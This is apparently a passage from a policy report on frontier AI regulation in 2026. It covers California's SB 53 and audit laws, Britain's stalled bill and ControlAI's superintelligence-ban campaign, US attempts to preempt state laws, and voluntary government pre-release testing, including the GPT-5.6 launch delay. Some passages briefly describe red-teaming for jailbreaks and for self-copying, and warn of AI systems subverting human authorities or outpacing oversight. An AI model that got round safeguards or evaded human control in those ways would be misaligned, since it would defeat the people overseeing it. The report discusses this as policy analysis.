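People still disagree about how much evidence should be needed to stop a release. It seems reasonable to require less when the restriction is short and easy to reverse, and more when it is long or permanent. One worrying test might be enough to delay a single model for a month, but not to ban a whole class of models. SB 1047 did not make this distinction. It would have prohibited a release for as long as the risk was unreasonable, and the developer would have had to decide, perhaps under commercial pressure, what "unreasonable" meant.

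### Auditors and other states

The fines in SB 53 depend on the attorney general bringing a case, which could be hard because companies write their own frameworks and can claim to know best what the wording means. In an early complaint in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

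In 2026, California passed two laws on who should check the companies' claims. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan to let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence in some injury lawsuits. This would have given companies a reason to seek outside review without forcing them to, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed people to report them for misconduct.

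Wiener won election to Congress in November 2026, and New York has passed a law of its own. Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have started. The delay may be useful, because many people who commented on the California report said that AI auditing lacked agreed standards and that auditors struggled to get access to models. If that hasn't changed by 2028, auditors may be able to confirm only that a company followed its own procedures, not that the procedures were good enough to make its models safe.

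## Britain: the campaign in Parliament for a frontier AI bill

In July 2024, the British government said it would seek binding rules for the most powerful AI models. California's legislature took about seven months to pass SB 1047, but by December 2026 the British government had not introduced a bill or set a date for one. By then, the campaign group ControlAI had drafted a bill that an MP brought to Parliament, a parliamentary committee had called for a new regulator, and the prime minister had told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point".

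### A promise without a bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto included a commitment on the safe development and use of frontier models. After winning, the party repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. The government would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", according to *The upcoming King’s Speech* (March 2026), an opinion piece in Computer Weekly. The piece also reports that the government missed its end-of-2024 target for a draft bill, and that a consultation expected in late autumn 2025 hadn't started by the spring.

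The promised bill was also narrow. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT.

Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI, told Parliament's human rights committee that existing laws already applied to AI and that the AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers, complemented those laws (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). In August he said the government would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he added that Britain was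 the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. By November, the government was arguing that countries should first agree on international principles.

These reasons for waiting are compatible, but each would justify legislating at a different point. The government might legislate after existing law failed, after a company refused a test, or after an international agreement, but it hasn't committed to doing so in any of these cases.

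### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, campaigns in public and briefs legislators. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group says that top experts consider the risk of extinction from AI to be on a par with nuclear war, and asks visitors to take action. The page features a Guardian article from December 2025 about scores of British parliamentarians who had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

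ControlAI also drafts bills for legislators. This helps ordinary MPs, who don't have a government department to draft legislation for them. The group drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In Washington, it has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

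Andrea Miotti, who leads the group, set out its arguments that month in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He presents superintelligence as a threat to national security because swarms of autonomous systems could overpower governments. He separates it from the AI that countries need for defence, science and economic growth, so a politician can support the ban without opposing AI in general. He also names supporters from rival camps, including Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

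Miotti thinks that slowing AI development, as Amodei proposes, would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He responds to the objection that China would carry on by arguing that a national ban has to come with an international policy to prevent and deter superintelligence everywhere, starting with agreements between pairs of countries.

These arguments won more support from individual legislators than from the government. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, had already mentioned ControlAI in February when he called for Britain to lead an international moratorium.

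It is hard to tell how much of this support came from the campaign. ControlAI reports on its own briefings and, as a campaign group, has an interest in counting a polite meeting as progress. The press independently reported the bill and the letter to Burnham, but those reports don't show what changed anyone's mind. The bill arrived less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Miotti called the public reaction to the resignation a prime opportunity. An MP who signed in mid-September could have been responding to the campaign, the news or both.

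### A ban that depends on what a system could do

Sobel's bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, so it would apply well before release and would cover systems that a company used only internally. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" (resources that could contribute to building superintelligence) and require Britain to seek an international ban.

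The bill defines superintelligence by a system's abilities rather than by a computing threshold. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This avoids Newsom's objection to SB 1047's size threshold, but without a reliable test, only a disaster would show whether a system could neutralise the authorities. Read literally, the definition might also include a hacking model that could disable the police's computers, though most people use "superintelligence" to mean something much more capable.

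The powers over precursors might matter more in practice, because officials could use them before anyone knew whether a system met the definition. They would also give officials a lot of discretion, since superintelligence would use the same chips and data centres as ordinary models.

### The human rights committee's report

On 14 September 2026, six days after Sobel introduced his bill, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law. The committee, which has up to 12 members from both Houses, had held ten sessions of oral evidence and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The report's examples include software that profiles prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

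According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. This finding applies to frontier models too. The law mostly applies once somebody uses a system, so responsibility falls on the user instead of the designer.

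The committee recommended:

- a ban on some uses of AI, with the details to follow a public consultation
- prior approval for other systems with a high risk of harming human rights
- duties for everyone in the supply chain, including the developers of the underlying models
- a single independent oversight body that could set codes of practice and punish violations.

Prior approval, as under the 1962 drug law, would suit software that profiles prisoners better than it would suit a general-purpose model. The committee went further for the most powerful systems. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that it wanted to prohibit the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, among other things.

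Sobel chairs the committee, so its report and his bill are not fully independent signs of support. But the report wasn't his project alone, since Lord Alton chaired the committee's last evidence session, in February.

Some of the evidence was less alarming. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

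### The government's reply

The government missed its two-month deadline to respond. The campaign group Privacy International joined others in writing to the prime minister to complain, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The response, published on 20 November, didn't commit the government to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or legal powers for the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The government promised only to keep the existing framework under review.

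Two days earlier, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in that framework. The missing measures include legal powers to get access to models, safety evidence before release, controls on internal deployment, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and a "power to stop". Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party.

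Burnham sounded at least as worried as the committees when he gave evidence to senior MPs on 30 November. He said the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He promised to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) says he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027.

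The compact would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wanted these common principles before a national law, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start before the summit. The summit is 40 months after the King's Speech and depends on Trump, who says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If Britain does wait for the G20, the group's least willing members can decide when Britain legislates.

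### Why the support didn't become a law

One reason is that the support was smaller than it sounds. The 70 signatories were about 5% of Parliament's roughly 1,400 members across both Houses. Even if all of them had been MPs, they would have been 11% of the House of Commons. Signing a letter is also much easier than voting against one's party.

The government's control of the timetable made it even harder for a minority to succeed. Ministers decide what the Commons debates on most days, and bills from individual MPs compete for time on a limited number of Fridays, when opponents can talk until it runs out. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law and that MPs often use them to put pressure on the government. Sobel's bill was due for its first full debate on 13 November, and Mondaq expected it to get little further without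 government backing.

This explains why Sobel couldn't pass his bill, but not why the Labour government, which has had a large majority since 2024, didn't pass its own. Ministers also found time for AI when they wanted to. In October 2026 they added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator, which the government resisted. Burnham conceded that the bill doesn't fully deal with AI.

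Fear of losing investment is a better explanation for the government's reluctance. Ministers have tried to make Britain Europe's leading destination for AI investment and have presented their lighter rules as an advantage over the EU's. The human rights committee found that the government had focused on growth. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the government's outlook "very optimistic and commercial-focused". Hunt complained in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that nations in general were desperately competing for the AI companies' money. None of this proves that a particular investor stopped the bill, but it does show that ministers thought they could lose investment.

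Concern about American goodwill may also have mattered, since nearly all the companies in question are American. But that concern had limits by autumn 2026, as the October clause would cover those companies and Burnham's warning to MPs openly contradicted Trump's position.

The third explanation, that voters don't care enough, is harder to test. The Computer Weekly article cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute which found the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Like the polls on superintelligence, this doesn't show that people vote on the issue. Labour left its promise unfulfilled for two years, which suggests ministers expected little political damage from breaking it. They became more active after the July incidents, when AI was in the news, so attention probably mattered.

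When that attention came, the government had no bill of its own ready. The human rights committee had recommendations, and ControlAI had a full text, but for a ban that ministers opposed. A published draft of Labour's narrower bill might have done in September 2026 what Kefauver's drug bill did in 1962. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

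### Whether waiting was reasonable

Britain can't do much alone about models that companies train in California. In 2026 the government rejected a proposed emergency "kill switch", and Mondaq argues that such a measure needs international agreement on when and how to use it. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that executives from Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee they wanted more consistent rules across countries. Global companies have an obvious interest in consistent rules, and calling for global rules can also be a way to postpone national ones. But a British law would protect few people if it only led companies to launch elsewhere first.

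The voluntary approach also had a success. The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview while the European Commission was still asking for access. A law might have made developers less cooperative while giving officials little they didn't already have.

A law from 2024 might also have regulated the wrong stage of development. The July 2026 break-ins happened during testing, and European lawyers are still arguing about whether the AI Act covers them. A British bill that applied only at public release would not have. In September, Narayan said his priority was to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). That would at least help against attacks from models that Britain doesn't control.

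These are good reasons not to rush a detailed law, but weaker reasons to leave the government without reserve powers. Voluntary testing protects the public only as long as companies cooperate, and a company is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide or a competitor is about to launch. If the government waited until then to start drafting a law, Parliament would probably need months to pass it, and the company could release its model in the meantime.

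Waiting also makes most sense if a government uses the time to prepare. The AI Security Institute learned a lot about the models, but ministers could have consulted on a draft bill in 2025 without committing to pass it. They would have found out which powers companies objected to and which ones officials needed. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports Sobel's complaint that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means recognising the growing risks too late.

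## The attempts to override US state AI laws

Republicans in Washington tried to override the frontier AI laws that US states were passing. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called preemption. Congress often uses preemption to replace differing state rules with one federal standard, but it has passed no frontier AI rules of its own. California, New York and Illinois are the only states with statutes written for frontier models. If Congress blocked these laws without replacing them, companies could again decide what to disclose before a release.

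### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so the clause could in principle have passed without Democratic votes. But Republican senators opposed it too, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* attributes this to objections from both parties, including Republican governors who worried about child safety and states' rights. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a key role in stopping the clause.

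Many people opposed the moratorium because it covered so many kinds of AI law. States had passed laws on political deepfakes, sexual images and hiring software, and anyone who wanted to keep one of these laws had a reason to oppose the whole moratorium. Most of the AI bills in state legislatures that year dealt with such harms, according to Brookings Institution research cited in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

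Few members of the coalition were mainly worried about very powerful AI. The exceptions were safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. Weaver and Cease report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that when 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against a similar ban that November, they singled out the risks to children.

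The safety groups nevertheless gained a lot from the vote. No state had enacted a frontier safety law by July 2025, but Newsom signed California's in September. The moratorium would have kept the state from enforcing this law on catastrophic risk until 2035, so governors and child-safety groups protected it by helping to defeat the moratorium.

Supporters of preemption concluded from the defeat that a bill would have a better chance if it included some federal rules and left the popular state laws alone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the main objection had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing", according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). Amy Bos of the industry group NetChoice thought Congress had been put off by the idea that states would lose all authority over AI.

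But first, in November 2025, Republicans tried much the same approach again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were "again shopping language" to block enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but this attempt failed too.

### The December order and the Colorado lawsuit

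President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president can't void a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue them.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs".
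- White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a state law would stay in force until Commerce referred it to the task force, the Justice Department sued, and a court blocked it.

The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but Commerce and the FTC missed their 11 March deadlines. Commerce's list, its funding conditions and the FTC's guidance were all still missing on 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FTC proposed a statement in July. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

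The first lawsuit came on 9 April, when Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. The department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the law, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

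The administration thus got much of what it wanted without winning in court, though the lawsuit was not the only reason. Polis and the state's attorney general, both Democrats, already had doubts about the original law, and the legislature had postponed it before the suit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Frontier safety laws don't deal with race or sex, so the equal protection argument doesn't threaten them, but one of xAI's own arguments could. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* reports that xAI also objected to Colorado's disclosure requirements as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. California's frontier law consists largely of disclosure requirements, so it would be vulnerable if a court accepted a broad version of this argument. *Executive Order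 On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (Farmer, 2026) reports that Trump's order also directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws whose reporting requirements may violate the First Amendment.

The White House also applied pressure informally. Axios reports that it called legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked.

### Offering federal rules in exchange

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for the AI law it wanted Congress to pass. It said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House,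 GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. This was shrewd, because concern for children had done much to defeat the moratorium.

The first detailed offer came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people used AI. In return, large developers would have had federal duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. These duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

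It was unclear at first what the draft would do to the three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said it would "federalize" them, meaning it would turn their main requirements into national ones, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

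Carson said the draft turned a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, into a ceiling that stops them from going further. ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but didn't think it justified preemption.

The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Its narrower preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The clause would leave in place laws protecting minors, rules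 for companies that use AI, and general laws.

The 2025 moratorium threatened many popular state laws in order to block a few that might restrain frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would override those few and leave most of the others in place. A governor who mainly cares about laws on chatbots and children therefore has little reason to fight it, which leaves the safety groups with fewer allies.

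They do get something in return, including a federal power to suspend a dangerous model, which California's law lacks. But ARI complained that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives a Commerce official 180 days to write the main rules, and Commerce had just missed a 90-day deadline to list state laws the president disliked. ARI also objected that the new preemption clause had no expiry date.

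By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Her new outline proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. This would answer Carson's main objection, but courts might struggle to apply it. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but from fewer companies, it wouldn't be obvious which law was more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

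Congress had still not preempted any state AI law in early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote that month. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so Trump could block a bill that let states keep stricter rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of EPIC and Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, both doubted at a panel on 1 December that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

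### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption say a patchwork of state laws makes AI expensive to develop and sell. States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a Multistate.ai count cited by S&P Global. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) says compliance is particularly hard for start-ups. A large company can spread the cost of a lawyer over millions of customers, which a start-up can't do.

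Some of the evidence for this is good. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Trahan's office notes that a California law on training data applies to developers of any size, including start-ups and open-source projects. Polis and his attorney general warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" makes it hard to build a strong technology sector. Their warning is somewhat credible because it came from Democrats in a state that was regulating AI.

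The argument is much weaker for frontier laws. Most of the 145 laws don't concern frontier models, and only three states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. Few start-ups earn enough to be subject to the heaviest duties in California's law. Trahan's office considered the three laws similar enough to combine into one national standard, which suggests that a company could meet much of what all three require with one safety plan.

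This could change if more states act. Massachusetts legislators are negotiating a bill that could require independent evaluations, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports that he withdrew earlier in 2026. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. By then, companies will have adapted to the state laws, and more states will have laws to lose.

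Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments Congress can learn from. Most of the safety rules in the June draft came from state laws, which supports his point. He also thinks three years without new state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". But he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. So even a prominent Republican opponent of broad preemption does not defend the state laws that matter most to the release of frontier models.

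Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then apply ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule is overridden if, for example, a company can't obey both it and the federal rule. This would remove contradictions but not the cost of following several compatible laws. Only a federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, would remove that cost, but it would also stop states from responding to dangers that Congress had missed.

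### Competition with China

When Trump signed the December order, he said "There's only going to be one winner here", which he thought would be the United States or China. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) also quotes him saying that companies could "forget it" if they needed 50 approvals from 50 states, because one hostile state could stop them.

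The lead he wants to protect is rarely more than six to twelve months by Amodei's estimate, so a few long delays could use it up. There is also a reasonable constitutional point, since foreign competition is a national concern and the legislature of California or New York answers only to its own state's voters, although its rules may affect the AI industry nationwide.

But California only requires developers to publish a report before a release, not to get the state's approval. If this paperwork delayed a launch by two weeks, it would use up about 8% of a six-month lead. Two weeks is probably an overestimate, since staff can write the report during testing. The objection is stronger against SB 1047, which had an open-ended bar on risky releases.

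There is little evidence that state laws are slowing AI development in the United States. At a discussion in May 2026, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute described a concern that a patchwork of state laws "could disrupt innovation", which is a prediction about future laws. Leading companies kept releasing frontier models in 2026 while California's law was in force.

The administration's chip policy also makes the argument less convincing. In December 2025, the month of the order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, a large supply of advanced chips would probably help Chinese developers catch up far more than requiring safety reports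 in California would.

Competition with China is a poor argument for removing state laws without replacing them. If the problem is that American companies face inconsistent rules, a strict federal law would solve it. If any delay is too dangerous, that objection also applies to the federal duties in the FRONTIER Act that would replace the state laws.

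## Government testing of models by agreement

While Congress argued over preemption, federal officials were already testing unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Britain made the first such agreements in 2023, and governments can make them without waiting for a legislature to act. In June 2026 the US government went further and asked OpenAI to delay a launch, which the company did for about two weeks.

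### Downing Street and Bletchley Park

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at Downing Street, as Perrigo recounts in *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025). He invited them to a summit on AI safety that November and, according to the copy of the article on DiscountMags, got each of them to promise his government access to their latest models before release. No other country had such an agreement. A month-old task force of officials, modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit, would test the models for dangers.

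Two technology investors, Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth, helped to carry out the plan. Clifford and Jonathan Black represented Sunak in talks with other governments and experts before the summit at Bletchley Park. Hogarth ran the task force. At the summit, the task force became the AI Safety Institute, which would test models before and after release, according to Finextra's *AI Safety Summit*.

Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports that Hogarth told the delegates nobody in the room knew for sure whether more computing power would bring new abilities or harms. Politicians who disagreed about the danger could support the same institute because its job was to find out.

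The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and says many of its people come from leading AI companies. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and later advised the prime minister on AI. People with this background know where to look for a model's weaknesses, but some of them are judging the work of former colleagues.

The companies' promises were vague, and nobody published the terms. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Politico reported in 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before a release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Some people in the field disputed the report, but outsiders couldn't check it without knowing what each company had agreed to. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and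 that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

### A duty to report, then agreements

At the Bletchley summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that week, which was stricter than anything in Britain because it required companies to report to the government. He relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence.

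The order (Federal Register, 2023) at first applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later chose. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These results had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself.

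Developers had to report bad results, but this part of the order didn't stop them from releasing the model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. Three days later he signed another order, reprinted by CounselStack, against AI policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation".

The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with it in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test unreleased models for threats to national security, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). Trump's officials thus extended voluntary testing to more companies after he had ended the compulsory reports.

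### What the testers do and who sees the results

In a typical evaluation, the developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished model on the company's servers. The testers measure what the model can do, for example by asking it to find and exploit flaws in software. They also try to get past its safeguards. Then they compare the results with those of earlier models and tell the developer what they found, ideally while there is still time to fix any problems.

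OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes similar tests that the company ran itself. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't put together a complete attack on its own. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to run automated attacks against the model's safeguards, looking for "universal jailbreaks", which work across many different requests. A government would need about 2,100 of the same chips running day and night to repeat that search in two weeks, so government testers depend heavily on work the developer has already done.

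Safeguards that block every attack in a test can also still fail many times in wide use. If testers try 300 independent attacks, a model whose safeguards fail 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of blocking them all. If criminals then made a million such attempts, about 10,000 would succeed.

Limited access makes testing harder. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that current practices suit companies better than the public or regulators. The institute's *Safety first?* adds that testers who can't see the training data will struggle to tell whether a model has dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw.

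The developer normally gets the results first, and the public sees what the institute or the company decides to publish. Britain's institute has been fairly open. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, it was the only body outside the United States allowed to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, and within a week it published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. American results may stay secret, because Trump's June 2026 order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, with officials sharing the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

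Neither institute can stop a release if the results are bad. They can only warn the developer and other officials, who decide whether to act. There is little public evidence that anyone has acted on such a warning. Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos from the public when the British institute published its warning. The best-documented case is the delay of GPT-5.6, but officials asked for it before CAISI had finished its tests.

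### The GPT-5.6 delay

On 24 June 2026 Altman told OpenAI's employees that the government had asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, its next family of models. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati broke the story the next day in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

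Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also intervened. OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plans for a limited release, but Lutnick called Altman to warn against going ahead until more agencies had signed off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

The officials hoped to keep advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states, according to Fortune (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

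OpenAI judged that the model was below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. But it conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have staged the launch to some extent even if the government hadn't asked, so it's hard to say how much of the delay the government caused.

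The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to employees that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). OpenAI said such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, and shouldn't become the long-term default.

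This is a stronger objection than the one to testing. Somebody has to choose the first group in any staged release, and officials may know better than OpenAI which hospitals and power companies most need protection. But whoever chooses also decides which businesses get the new model before their competitors do. OpenAI didn't name the partners, so outsiders couldn't check the choices for favouritism.

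The restriction was also broader than its purpose suggests, covering two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as well as the flagship, Sol. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as its previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. For some customers, the restriction therefore delayed a lower price more than new abilities, although OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking tests for all three models.

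Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI ran additional tests during the preview and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July the press reported that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch (CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

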